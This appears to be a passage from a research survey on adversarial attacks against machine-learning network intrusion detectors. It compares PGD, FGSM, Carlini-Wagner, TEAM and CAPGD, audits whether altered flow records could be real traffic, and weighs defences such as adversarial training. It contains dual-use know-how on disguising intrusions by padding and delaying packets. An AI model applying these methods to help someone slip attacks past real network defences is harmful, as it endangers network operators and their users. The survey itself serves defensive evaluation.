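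The more sensible norm depends on the intrusion. A limit per packet suits a flood, because its force depends on its packet rate. An intruder who has to finish before a session times out cares more about the total.

You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLAA*, object to norms altogether. They argue that similarity to the original matters for images, where a person might notice the change, but that traffic only has to obey the protocol and still carry out the intrusion. Their attack builds packets one at a time by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test PGD. They are right about what makes traffic valid, but a norm can still roughly measure how much padding and delay an evasion requires.

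### An attack that can only add bytes and delay

In 2019, Hartl and colleagues ran the most careful of these experiments on the detector described earlier, which has three LSTM layers of 512 units. On unaltered CIC-IDS2017 traffic it detected 99.1% of attack flows, compared with 99.2% for a feed-forward network that read complete flow records. On UNSW-NB15 it detected 72.6%, compared with 82.9% for the feed-forward network.

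The attacker may change only two of the fifteen features, packet length and the delay since the previous packet (inter-arrival time). It can't shrink packets, because they would carry less information, or shorten delays, because the network might not be able to deliver the packets any sooner. It can alter only its own packets, except in botnet and backdoor traffic, where it controls both ends.

Projection enforces these rules after each gradient step. Each editable value must stay within $[x_i,\ x_i+\varepsilon]$, instead of the usual $[x_i-\varepsilon,\ x_i+\varepsilon]$, and every other value at $x_i$. Clipping each value still gives the nearest allowed point. If a step would shorten the attacker's 200-byte packet to 180 bytes and lengthen the server's 400-byte reply to 430, projection restores both original sizes. It keeps an increase in the attacker's packet from 200 to 230 bytes if ε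 allows it.

Hartl and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises

$$d(X,\tilde X) + \kappa\,\max\big(Z(\tilde X),\,\delta\big)$$

where $X$ is the original flow, $\tilde X$ the altered one, $d$ their 1-norm distance and $Z$ the detector's logit. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much evasion matters relative to distance. The margin $\delta$ is −0.2, which corresponds to 55% confidence that the flow is benign. It leaves some room for error because the network between attacker and victim adds random delays. Once the logit falls below $\delta$, the second term stays constant and the attack only works on making the change smaller.

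FGSM was the fastest attack and the least effective. One-sided limits probably hurt it more than the iterative attacks. If the first gradient points towards a shorter packet, FGSM can't change that packet at all, whereas in an iterative attack the sign may reverse after other packets have changed.

Carlini-Wagner was the most effective attack. A larger $\kappa$ raised its success rate but made the changes larger and more burdensome. It succeeded on about 80% of attack samples at distances that Hartl and colleagues considered acceptable, which is a high rate given that the attacker can only pad and delay its own packets.

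The ranking of PGD below Carlini-Wagner is harder to interpret. To make the comparison fair, Hartl and colleagues limited FGSM and PGD to the average max-norm distance of the Carlini-Wagner examples. This still favours Carlini-Wagner on difficult flows, where it could exceed that average. But a larger limit didn't significantly improve PGD, so the limit was probably not the main reason PGD ranked lower.

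Hartl and colleagues conclude that attacks should target the logit instead of the loss. This is plausible, since the loss gradient shrinks as confidence approaches 1, and their detector's confidence stays near 1 for most of a long flow. However, they don't report PGD's step size or number of steps. If the steps were too short to reach the original limit, as in Rajhans and Khawarev's experiment, raising the limit would have no effect. The result is decent evidence that PGD can underestimate an LSTM's weakness, but not that a well-tuned PGD would.

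Success also varied by attack type. SQL injection flows were easy to disguise. Hartl and colleagues expected this because these flows resemble benign traffic more closely than floods do. For port scans against a firewall, detection never fell below 66%. A probe that the firewall drops may consist of a single packet, which would leave the attacker little to change.

### The Adversarial Robustness Score

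High recall doesn't imply robustness. The detector easily caught one slow denial-of-service attack, SlowHTTPTest, but small changes were enough to hide it. Hartl and colleagues therefore proposed the Adversarial Robustness Score (ARS), the average distance of the half of the flows that are easiest to disguise:

$$\mathrm{ARS} = \frac{1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}\sum_{s\in\tilde S} d_s$$

Here $N$ is the number of attack flows, $d_s$ is the distance needed to disguise flow $s$, and $\tilde S$ contains the $\lceil N/2\rceil$ flows with the smallest distances. A flow that the attack can't disguise has an infinite distance.

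Suppose six flows need changes of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 6, 20 and infinity, measured in summed standard deviations, to evade detection. The ARS is the average of the three smallest, 1.0, and raising the 20 to 2,000 would not change it. Hartl and colleagues compute the score by running Carlini-Wagner with a small $\kappa$ and increasing it until at least half of the flows evade detection and no flow still detected could belong to the closest half. If fewer than half ever evade detection, the score is infinite.

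The cut-off at one half makes the ARS insensitive to outliers, but it can also make the score misleading. If a defence protected four of the six flows completely and left the other two at distances of 0.5 and 1, the score would be infinite, even though a third of the attacks could still succeed with small changes. Hartl and colleagues call the 50% threshold arbitrary and suggest looking at the success rate when the score is infinite. Reporting both the score and the success rate makes sense in every case. The score also depends on the attack used to measure it, since a weak attack finds larger distances or none.

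### Early packets and unimportant features

The detector's confidence rose over the first few packets of a flow and then stayed close to 1 for most attack types. Changing a feature in a later packet usually had little effect. This pattern resembles the three-packet example, and it means an attacker gains most by altering the start of a connection. It also slightly reduces the hindsight problem, because the attacker has to predict only the first few replies.

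Hartl and colleagues then examined which features the detector relied on. One common test replaces a feature with random values from elsewhere in the dataset and measures the loss of accuracy. They consider this unreliable because it creates combinations of values that did not occur in training. Their alternative, feature dropout, trains a network with features missing at random and an extra input that marks each missing feature. They then measure how well the network performs without a given feature.

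| Feature (CIC-IDS2017) | Accuracy lost with random values | Accuracy lost with feature dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 20.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Packet length | 16.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Destination port | 7.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Inter-arrival time | 2.4 points | 0 points |

Packet length and inter-arrival time have almost no importance by the dropout measure, yet changing only these two features disguised most attacks. Both findings can hold because other features carry much of the same information. A network trained without packet length can use those features instead, but a network that has learned to use packet length still responds when an attacker changes it.

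Hartl and colleagues call the first property feature importance and the second feature sensitivity. They estimate sensitivity from the mutual information between a feature and the detector's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Someone who ranks features by importance alone could wrongly conclude that an attacker has nothing useful to change.

An easy defence would be to remove the features that the attacker can alter. Without packet lengths and delays, the detector resisted the attacks completely, but necessarily so, since the attacker had nothing left to alter. Removing these features only from packets sent towards the victim still let botnets evade detection, because they control traffic in both directions.

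Flow accuracy fell from 99.7% to 99.3%, which more than doubled the number of errors. Accuracy per packet fell further, from 99.1% to 98% when the features were removed in one direction and to 96.7% when they were removed in both. Hartl and colleagues infer that lengths and delays matter most in the first packets, so the defence reduces the early warning that justified reading packets.

### Retraining the packet detector

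Hartl and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They added one Carlini-Wagner example for each attack flow, labelled it as an attack, and alternated between training the network and improving the examples against its latest version. After a few epochs (passes through the training data), the attack could no longer disguise many flows in most categories. After 50 epochs, accuracy had barely changed, recall was slightly higher, and precision was slightly lower.

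This defence is more convincing than the ones tested on stored examples, because the attack kept adapting to the network. It also worked better than Debicha and colleagues' retraining on flow records, perhaps because the attacker in their study could change every feature in either direction. Still, the attack refined its examples only ten gradient steps at a time. A longer attack on the finished network, started from several different points, would be a stricter test.

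In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors that monitor sequences of CAN messages in vehicles. Some of these detectors predict the next message and raise an alarm when the real one differs too much. An altered message can therefore affect such a detector twice, first when the detector compares it with the prediction and again as part of the history the detector uses to make its next prediction.

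Gradient attacks built with full knowledge of the detector reduced its performance by up to 60% on the harder of two datasets. Detectors based on autoencoders, which compress a sequence and try to reconstruct it, were more robust.

Longari and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues on an LSTM that monitors Ethernet traffic inside a car. FGSM and BIM cut the LSTM's recall to as little as 2%, and retraining restored it to about 98%. Although FGSM was the weakest attack in Hartl's comparison, this result suggests that it can still be very effective against an LSTM in other conditions.

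### Sequences of flow records

Some recurrent detectors read a series of flow records instead of packets. In *TEAM*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) designed an attack on these detectors. Their detectors for NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017 take windows of eight records. TEAM alters the first six and leaves the last two, which are also malicious, unchanged.

Liu and colleagues use a surrogate detector's gradient to train an autoencoder, which makes intrusion records look normal by rewriting the features they consider irrelevant to the intrusion's function. The surrogate is trained on only half of the target's training data, so it may carry information from past records forward differently from the target. To compensate, they multiply the surrogate's recurrent weights, and some of its input weights, by a constant, a step they call "time dilation". They describe the attack as white-box when the surrogate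 and target have the same architecture, but by the usual definition it is a transfer attack, because the attacker never uses the target's own gradient.

The table shows their results for distributed denial-of-service records in CIC-IDS2017, with a surrogate of the same type as the target. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is similar to the LSTM but simpler. The last two columns give the detector's miss rate on the unaltered attack records that came directly after the six altered ones.

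| Target | Missed before the attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | TEAM | Next record | Record after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.04% | 53.6% | 40.1% | 100% | 35.3% | 7.1% |
| LSTM | 0.58% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 62.0% |
| GRU | 0.04% | 90.6% | 100% | 100% | 95.6% | 80.2% |

TEAM had a clear advantage only on the plain recurrent network, as Carlini-Wagner did about as well on the LSTM and GRU. On NSL-KDD denial-of-service records, PGD raised the plain network's miss rate only from 22.9% to 26.2%, while TEAM raised it to 100%. Liu and colleagues did not test FGSM or BIM.

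The comparison with PGD isn't very informative, though, because TEAM has no limit on how far it can move the features it edits, and the paper doesn't give PGD's perturbation budget, step size or number of steps. Some PGD figures also look like copying errors. For port scans, the reported results for LSTM and GRU surrogates are identical to two decimal places on all three targets.

The effect of time dilation varied by model and dataset. Without it, TEAM's success on NSL-KDD denial-of-service records fell to 68.6% on the plain network and 59% on the GRU, but stayed at 100% on the LSTM. On CIC-IDS2017, success on the GRU was 100% with or without time dilation for every attack type except web attacks.

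In TEAM, the six altered records leave the network in a state that makes it miss the next attack too, even though that record is unaltered. The effect is weaker one record later, especially in the plain network. The same mechanism operates in the three-packet example, where changing only the first packet turned the next two states negative.

The attack didn't work everywhere. On NSL-KDD, the miss rate for the next denial-of-service record rose only from 21.8% to 25.9% on the plain network. On CIC-IDS2017, the detectors already missed more than 90% of unaltered denial-of-service records in those two positions at the end of each window, although their overall miss rates for this type were between 3% and 24%. This makes them poor subjects for testing the attack.

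The six-record window also favours the attacker. A sensor on a busy network sees flows from many hosts, so six consecutive records are likely to come from one attacker during a flood but not during a quiet intrusion.

### Are LSTMs more robust?

Raj and colleagues' LSTM, mentioned earlier, reads a single flow record as a sequence of length one. Raj and colleagues suggest that its gates might filter out small perturbations as noise. An LSTM updates its memory $c$ by

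$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $f_t$ is the forget gate, $i_t$ is the input gate and $\tilde c_t$ is the new information. With one time step and the usual starting memory of zero, the first term vanishes. The forget gate has nothing to act on, and the layer becomes a feed-forward layer with an unusual activation function. The input and output gates could still dampen a perturbation, but nothing in that experiment can show whether memory of earlier packets helps.

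*BERTector* (2025) has a similar limitation. It compares a detector based on a language model with other networks on NSL-KDD, whose records contain no packet sequences. Under one type of random noise, the LSTM was 68.1% accurate, the plain recurrent network 66.2% and the feed-forward network 65.8%. *BERTector* calls this an adversarial test, but the noise doesn't use the gradient, so the LSTM's lead of about two points is weak evidence of how the networks would compare under PGD.

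The tests on real sequences give no sign of extra robustness either. Li and colleagues' LSTM lost nearly all its recall, and PGD succeeded more often on Liu and colleagues' LSTM than on their plain recurrent network. Settling the question would require training an LSTM on packets and a feed-forward network on flow records from the same traffic, and giving the attacker the same control over the packets in both cases.

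### Transformers that read bytes

More recent models use transformers, the architecture behind large language models, to process packet bytes. *PERO* (2026) reports that one of these models, ET-BERT, classified encrypted traffic with over 97% accuracy across seven tasks.

PGD doesn't apply directly to a model that treats bytes as tokens. Such a model converts each token to a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient gives a direction in which to change the embedding, but a small step usually produces one that doesn't match any byte. Papernot and colleagues had the same problem with words. An attacker can search for replacement bytes that move the embedding in roughly the right direction, but this is no longer PGD in its original form.

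*Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) compares a new model, Nepco, with three transformers (ET-BERT, TraGe and TrafficFormer) by changing bytes at random or according to their importance to the model. All four were more sensitive to changes in the important bytes. When trained on data with similar changes, every model kept a class-averaged F1 score above 0.84. This is encouraging for these changes, but an attacker who recomputes the gradient after each replacement might do considerably more damage.

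## Audits of whether the altered records could be real traffic

To audit adversarial examples, researchers first train a detector and alter malicious records with FGSM, BIM or PGD, as in any other white-box experiment. They then convert the altered values back into bytes, seconds and packets and check each record against rules that real traffic must obey. In addition to the attack's success rate, they measure the share of altered records that break at least one rule.

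### One record through the checks

Suppose a detector uses min-max scaling over ranges of 100 seconds, 204 packets, 100,000 bytes and 1,500 bytes per packet. FGSM with ε = 0.1 and no clipping might change a malicious TCP connection like this (the figures are invented for the example):

| Feature | Original | After FGSM | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | 2 s | −8 s | below zero |
| **Packets** | 10 | 30.4 | not a whole number |
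| **Bytes** | 5,000 | 15,000 | none on its own |
| **Bytes per packet** | 500 | 350 | 15,000 / 30.4 is 493 |
| **TCP, UDP, ICMP** | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | matches no protocol |

A range check catches the negative duration, and a type check catches the fractional packet. A one-hot check requires a single 1 among the protocol columns and zeros in the rest, so it rejects the last row. A relation check divides bytes by packets and compares the result with the stated average.

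Software can repair most of this by clipping the duration to 0, rounding the packet count to 30, restoring TCP and recomputing the average as 500. The repaired record passes all four checks, but it differs from the one the attack computed, so it has to go through the detector again. If the drop to 350 bytes per packet fooled the detector, the repair has undone the attack. The repaired record also describes 30 packets sent in zero time, which none of the four checks would detect.

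### Every FGSM and BIM example failed

Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues ran one of the first such audits in *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* (2020). They trained a feed-forward detector on NSL-KDD and altered the malicious test records with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, JSMA and three versions of Carlini-Wagner. FGSM had a budget of 0.1, and BIM took 100 steps of 0.001. One FGSM example contained two impossible values, −0.1 for the yes-no field that records a successful login and 1.1 for the proportion of connections to the same service.

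The group extended the audit in 2022 to UNSW-NB15 and CIDDS-001, a four-week capture from a virtual network in 2017. Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, a doctoral thesis, reprints that article. It defines four ways for a record to be invalid: a value out of range, a fraction in a yes-no field, membership of several categories at once, and values that contradict one another. The group measured the first three. These are the results for NSL-KDD:

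| Attack | Columns changed, on average | Out of range | Fraction in a yes-no field | Several categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FGSM** | 120.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **BIM** | 120.94 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **DeepFool** | 120.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Carlini-Wagner, Euclidean** | 13.85 | 99.4% | 100% | 0% |
| **Carlini-Wagner, max norm** | 16.96 | 73.7% | 75.5% | 28.3% |
| **Carlini-Wagner, fewest features** | 3.74 | 70.3% | 58.0% | 0.2% |
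| **JSMA** | 2.32 | 0.01% | 31.9% | 31.0% |

Every FGSM and BIM example from the other two datasets, which have 196 and 35 columns, also failed all three tests. Both attacks changed nearly every column.

Most of the FGSM result follows from arithmetic. A step of 0.1 can't move a yes-no or one-hot column to another valid value, so the column stays valid only if its gradient is exactly zero. Almost any network with one-hot inputs would give the same result, so the 100% figure is due to the attack rather than the detector. The audit didn't include PGD, but a random start would put fractions in these columns before the first gradient step.

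The out-of-range figures are weaker evidence. The researchers turned off clipping to see each attack's full effect, and clipping would have prevented nearly all of these failures, though not those in the table's other two columns. The permitted range also runs only from the smallest to the largest value in the test set, so a download slightly bigger than any in that set would count as impossible. Still, some of the values could not occur in real traffic. FGSM gave one CIDDS-001 connection a duration of −22 seconds, and a Carlini-Wagner example had a time-to-live of 474 in a field that can't exceed 255.

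JSMA looks the most practical because it changes few columns, and Merzouk initially judges it the best suited to traffic. However, its failure rate varied between experiments. In 2020, 67% of its NSL-KDD examples had a fractional value in a binary field, compared with 32% two years later on a very similar network. Each figure comes from a single trained detector.

The thesis leaves one puzzle open. FGSM, BIM and JSMA reduced detection to almost exactly the same level on each dataset, and Merzouk writes that no clear justification is known. The detection rates suggest one:

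| | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 | CIDDS-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unaltered attacks detected** | 74.20% | 88.01% | 99.52% |
| **Detected after FGSM** | 25.80% | 11.99% | 0.47% |

Each column adds up to 100%, allowing for rounding, as would happen if the attacks reversed all of the detector's answers. The group used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose default labels can push missed attacks towards detection. If that is the explanation, FGSM hid nearly every record that the detector had caught, the 25.80% "still detected" on NSL-KDD are the ones it had originally missed, and the attacks were more effective than the reported rates imply. None of the FGSM or BIM examples was valid.

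### Where the figure of 80.3% comes from

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) report that up to 80.3% of adversarial examples are invalid. They also used NSL-KDD and altered only malicious records. They tested seven attacks, including FGSM, BIM and PGD, on a detector with three hidden layers.

The text gives 80.3% as the top of a range and doesn't attribute it to a particular attack. It describes FGSM, BIM and PGD together as poorly suited to intrusion detection because they change every feature, and reports that Carlini-Wagner had the lowest invalid rate.

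Grini and colleagues' rate is below Merzouk's 100%, although the dataset is the same and the attacks are similar. The main difference is that Grini and colleagues repair the yes-no fields before testing them. They describe rounding each field to the nearest whole number, then checking that the record has exactly one protocol and that its service and connection-status flag are possible under that protocol. For example, a record with a UDP-only service fails if its protocol is TCP.

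But rounding to the nearest whole number would undo any change smaller than 0.5, so at a typical budget nearly every record would get its original protocol, service and flag back and pass. The published pseudocode may explain why so many failed. It converts the fields to integers by casting, which in most programming languages drops the decimals, so a TCP column at 0.9 becomes 0 and the record has no protocol. The pseudocode also keeps only TCP records, so it would discard valid UDP and ICMP records. If the experiment followed this procedure and counted every discarded record as invalid, 80.3% overstates the share of records that break these rules.

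The filter is also too lenient with continuous features. Grini and colleagues present their handling of numerical dependencies as their advance over earlier work, but the pseudocode doesn't check the range of any continuous feature or the relation between any two, so a negative byte count would pass.

When Grini and colleagues generated examples against a convolutional network, the share of invalid examples was even higher than 80.3%: FGSM, BIM and PGD produced no valid ones. They take this as a sign that complex models are more robust, but the attacks had no information about the validity rules, so the result doesn't show that valid examples were hard to find. Under the casting procedure, a gradient that consistently lowered the TCP column would be enough to invalidate every example.

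They then tested other classifiers on the examples made against the feed-forward detector, before and after filtering the examples. The table gives the "severity" in percent. They don't define this term, but it appears to be the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong.

| Classifier | FGSM | BIM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Support vector machine** | 36.1 → 1.6 | 51.8 → 1.7 | 53.8 → 1.7 | 36.3 → 25.6 |
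| **Random forest** | 42.1 → 4.2 | 48.0 → 4.3 | 48.0 → 4.3 | 41.6 → 4.3 |
| **Nearest neighbours** | 35.8 → 0.8 | 37.7 → 0.9 | 38.4 → 0.9 | 35.4 → 44.1 |
| **Convolutional network** | 23.2 → 0.1 | 54.7 → 0.2 | 54.4 → 0.2 | 23.8 → 10.0 |

BIM and PGD were more than twice as effective as FGSM against the convolutional network before filtering, but all three were almost harmless to it afterwards. JSMA kept more of its effect on three of these four classifiers, and its severity against nearest neighbours rose. Removing examples can't add successes, so the figures after filtering are probably percentages of the surviving examples only.

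That is the only rise among the paper's 42 combinations of classifier and attack, so it can't support the conclusion's statement that constraining examples to valid ranges "often amplifies" their impact.

### Checking relations between features

Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested the contradictions that the earlier audits had left out. Their feed-forward detector for UNSW-NB15 has 49 inputs, 24 for timing and 25 for volume. It caught 4,788 of 4,937 unaltered denial-of-service records, and they calculated attack success rates only on those 4,788.

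The audit used eight checks. Three compare byte totals that the exporter records twice, for the whole flow and for each direction. One requires the variance of packet length to equal the square of its standard deviation. Three require the mean packet length to lie between the minimum and the maximum. The last requires all thirteen reply features to stay at zero in flows without reply packets. Every unaltered record passed, so the attack must have caused any failure.

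FGSM was run with increasingly large changes until one worked. PGD took 30 steps of ε/30 without a random start, so it is BIM as defined earlier. The table shows the results at the largest budget, ε = 0.1. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Features changed | Attack | Evaded detection | Evaded but broke a check | Evaded and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | FGSM | 2,942 (61.4%) | 58 | 2,884 (60.2%) |
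| **Timing** | PGD | 2,872 (60.0%) | 1,618 | 1,254 (26.2%) |
| **Volume** | FGSM | 3,467 (72.4%) | 3,422 | 45 (0.9%) |
| **Volume** | PGD | 3,895 (81.3%) | 3,894 | 1 (0.02%) |
| **Both** | FGSM | 2,910 (60.8%) | 2,867 | 43 (0.9%) |
| **Both** | PGD | 3,871 (80.8%) | 3,865 | 6 (0.1%) |

When the attacks could change volume features, PGD evaded detection more often than FGSM, but almost none of its successes survived the checks.

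The variance of packet lengths in a flow must equal the square of their standard deviation, but raising both features by the same scaled amount can break this rule. Suppose the standard deviation is 100 bytes and the variance is 10,000, with scaling ranges of 700 and 490,000. Raising each feature by a tenth of its range gives a standard deviation of 170 and a variance of 59,000, but the variance should be 170 squared, or 28,900.

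The checks hardly cover timing, where the results look much more worrying. Only the rule about missing replies involves any timing features. A record would pass even if its average gap between packets were longer than its longest gap, which is impossible, so the 2,884 FGSM successes cannot all be counted as feasible evasions.

The same rule explains the difference between FGSM and PGD in those rows, since all the timing violations came from nonzero values in reply features that should have been zero. If the software clipped values at zero, FGSM would leave such a feature at zero whenever its only gradient pointed downwards. In an iterative attack such as PGD, the gradient's sign can reverse at a later step and raise the feature above zero.

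Espindola and colleagues also altered the timing and lengths of packets and ran the exporter again. None of the resulting records broke a check. This is reassuring about the checks but not very surprising, because the exporter computes both byte totals and both measures of spread from the same packets. Espindola and colleagues don't report how many of these records evaded the detector, and the size of the packet changes has no direct equivalent in ε. The comparison therefore distinguishes the two ways of producing a record but doesn't show which is the more effective attack.

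### Success rate and correlation

In the same study, Espindola and colleagues measured how much each attack changed the correlations between features by averaging the absolute change in Pearson's correlation coefficient over all pairs of features. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two features follow a straight line across many records.

An attack can succeed without changing the correlations between features. Success depends on whether each record crosses the detector's threshold, and adding 100 bytes to the same feature in every record might push them all across it. The correlations would stay the same because every value of that feature shifts by the same amount. Random edits could also change the correlations without making the detector misclassify a single record.

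In the experiment, PGD evaded detection about equally often when it changed only volume features (81.3%) and when it changed both kinds (80.8%), but the average change in correlation was 0.063 for volume features alone and 0.267 for both kinds. When FGSM changed both kinds, raising the budget above 0.05 increased the change in correlation and reduced the number of records that evaded detection.

Correlation can't replace checks on individual records. If 100 bytes are added to only one of two duplicate totals in every record, their correlation stays at exactly 1, although the totals no longer match in any record. Merzouk suggests using a table of correlations to discover relations between features. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but someone still has to work out which are relations real traffic must follow. Two features can be strongly correlated because of how people on one network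 behave, and an attacker doesn't have to behave the same way.

### Do invalid examples matter?

One defence of the unconstrained experiments is that an invalid example still exposes a fragile model. If a tiny change to the inputs reverses the answer, a valid change may well do the same. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues (2020) provide some support in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*. A version of JSMA that obeyed their constraints succeeded on most attempted inputs, and they call intrusion data "highly fragile". According to Grini and colleagues, however, those constraints mainly covered categories such as protocol and service, and covered relations between numbers less thoroughly.

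Critics reply that a success rate based on impossible records misstates the threat. Grini and colleagues worry that it could misdirect defence budgets. Debicha and colleagues, for example, showed that FGSM, BIM and PGD can sharply reduce a detector's accuracy, but a network operator can't tell from that loss how many intrusions would get through.

The reply seems stronger where the claim is about attackers on a network. In Grini and colleagues' results, most of the damage from FGSM, BIM and PGD disappeared after filtering, so an attack's success before filtering was a poor guide to its success afterwards. Invalid examples are still a good reason to search for valid ones. They also matter directly if an intruder can tamper with the exporter's output and so write any numbers. Even then, the detector's operator could run the same checks and reject most of the altered records.

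Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) observe that most papers on intrusion detectors in adversarial settings don't discuss how realistic their attacks are. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies from all fields that use tabular data and assessed the attacks' feasibility separately from their success. They divide feasibility into three requirements: the attack must leave unchangeable features alone, every value must have a permitted type and range, and related features must agree.

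The traffic audits cover only parts of this list. Merzouk checked types, ranges and categories, and Espindola and colleagues mostly checked whether features agree with each other. Neither audit requires the features that an attacker can't control to stay unchanged, so a record could pass every check in both and still require the victim's server to send longer replies.

Merzouk therefore calls the criteria necessary but not sufficient. An attack that enforced them during its search would avoid the failures counted here, but someone would still have to produce the packets, confirm that the exporter turns them into the intended record, and check that the intrusion still works.

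## Versions of projected gradient descent that respect traffic constraints

Most white-box experiments on flow records let PGD move anywhere in a box around the original record, so the attack could produce impossible traffic. Researchers have since built traffic constraints into the attack, using masks, weights, penalties and repairs.

### Masks, weights, penalties and repairs

The simplest method is a mask, like the one Mohammadian and colleagues used to restrict FGSM to forward packets. Hartl and colleagues' one-sided limits on packet length and delay also control the direction of the change. But a mask can't keep two editable features consistent with each other.

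An attacker may be able to change a feature only with difficulty. Teuffenbach and colleagues, in *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, include the difficulty of changing each feature in the function that the attack optimises. A simple version of this idea gives each feature a weight $w_i$ and limits $w_i|\delta_i|$ to $\varepsilon$. The best single step is then

$$\delta_i = \frac{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)}{w_i}$$

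With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a feature with a weight of 1 can move by 0.2, and a feature with a weight of 4 by only 0.05. An infinite weight has the same effect as a mask.

Teuffenbach and colleagues also define a measure of attack cost, so an evaluation can report how difficult an evasion was as well as whether it worked. The weights are a matter of judgement, because someone has to decide how much harder it is to change a packet count than a delay, and the answer may differ between a flood and a password-guessing attack. Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) write in *NetDiffuser* that Teuffenbach's group evaded deep-learning detectors on CIC-IDS2017 with iterative FGSM and Carlini-Wagner.

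A penalty measures how badly a record breaks a rule, and the attack subtracts it from the loss. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, list the translations:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b)$ |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ |
| $a$ is one of several permitted values | distance to the nearest permitted value |
| two rules must both hold | sum of their penalties |
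| at least one of two rules must hold | the smaller penalty |

If a record has a mean packet length of 600 bytes and a maximum of 500, the penalty is 100 before scaling. It falls to zero once the mean no longer exceeds the maximum.

A repair recalculates dependent features from the others. This removes violations, which penalties only discourage, but it needs a rule that gives the feature's exact value, such as "bytes per second equals bytes divided by duration". A rule like "the minimum can't exceed the mean" is not enough, because many values satisfy it.

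### A repair on three features

Suppose a detector reads duration, bytes and bytes per second, scaled by ranges of 10 seconds, 10,000 bytes and 1,000 bytes per second. Its logit is $d - b + 2r - 1.15$, and a positive logit means "attack". In these units, the rate $r$ has to equal $b/d$. The table shows what happens to a malicious record with a max-norm budget of 0.1:

| | Duration | Bytes | Bytes per second | Logit |
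|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 4 s | 2,000 | 500 | 0.05 |
| **After PGD** | 3 s | 3,000 | 400 | −0.35 |
| **After PGD and repair** | 3 s | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.85 |
| **Longer connection** | 5 s | 2,000 | 400 | −0.05 |

PGD evades the detector with an impossible record, whose rate doesn't match the 1,000 bytes per second implied by 3,000 bytes in 3 seconds. The repair corrects the rate, but the detector then flags the record more confidently than before. The corrected rate also differs from the original by half the feature's range, which is five times the budget. The attacker can evade the detector with a valid record, within the budget, by sending the same bytes over 5 seconds.

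Subtracting a penalty from the loss would rank these records sensibly, giving 0.72 for the longer connection, 0.67 for the original and 0.28 for the impossible record. But a gradient attack may never reach the longer connection. From the original record, a signed step of 0.01 shortens the duration, adds bytes and lowers the rate, which breaks the rule. The penalty's gradient then reverses all three signs, so the next step restores the original. With exact arithmetic and a fixed step, the attack alternates between these two records forever.

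Repairing the record after each step doesn't solve this, because the penalty stays at zero and the detector's own gradient still leads the attack to shorten the connection and add bytes. Substituting $b/d$ for the rate before computing the gradient would work better. The derivative of the logit with respect to duration is then $1 - 2b/d^2 = -1.5$ instead of $+1$, so the attack lengthens the connection. With bytes masked, one step reaches the valid evasion.

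### From CPGD to CAPGD

Simonetto and colleagues introduced constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD) in 2021. It replaces the loss in PGD with

$$L'(x) = L(\theta, x, y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}_i(x)$$

and otherwise takes gradient steps and projects them back into the budget. CPGD had a low success rate, and in 2024 Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, proposed a successor, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD). Each iteration first computes an ordinary projected step and then mixes it with the previous move:

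$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta_t\nabla L'(x_t)\big)$$

$$x_{t+1} = R\Big(\Pi\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z_{t+1}-x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t-x_{t-1})\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is projection onto the budget, $R$ is the repair and $\eta_t$ is the step size.

The momentum in the second line and the step size both work as in Auto-PGD. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$ and halves when progress stalls. In a run of ten steps, CAPGD first checks for stalled progress after the third step. CAPGD also runs from two starting points, the original record and a random point within the budget, in case every improvement near the original leads to an invalid record.

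The repair covers only rules that set one feature equal to a formula. Because it comes after projection, it can push a record outside the $\varepsilon$ budget, as in the three-feature example. An attack therefore counts as successful only if the final record fools the model, obeys every rule and stays within $\varepsilon$.

Simonetto and colleagues tested both attacks on five neural architectures for tabular data (TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME). The four datasets cover phishing web addresses, credit scoring, survival in intensive care and botnet traffic. They limited every perturbation to a Euclidean norm of 0.5 and attacked only correctly classified records of the critical class, such as phishing addresses or botnets. On the phishing and botnet data, their "robust accuracy" is therefore the detection rate after the attack.

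CAPGD was far more effective than CPGD on three of the datasets. TabTransformer detected 93.6% of phishing addresses before any attack, 91.9% after CPGD and 10.9% after CAPGD. Across the benchmark, CPGD succeeded on 132 records. CAPGD succeeded on all of those and on 6,597 others where both CPGD and an older gradient attack failed.

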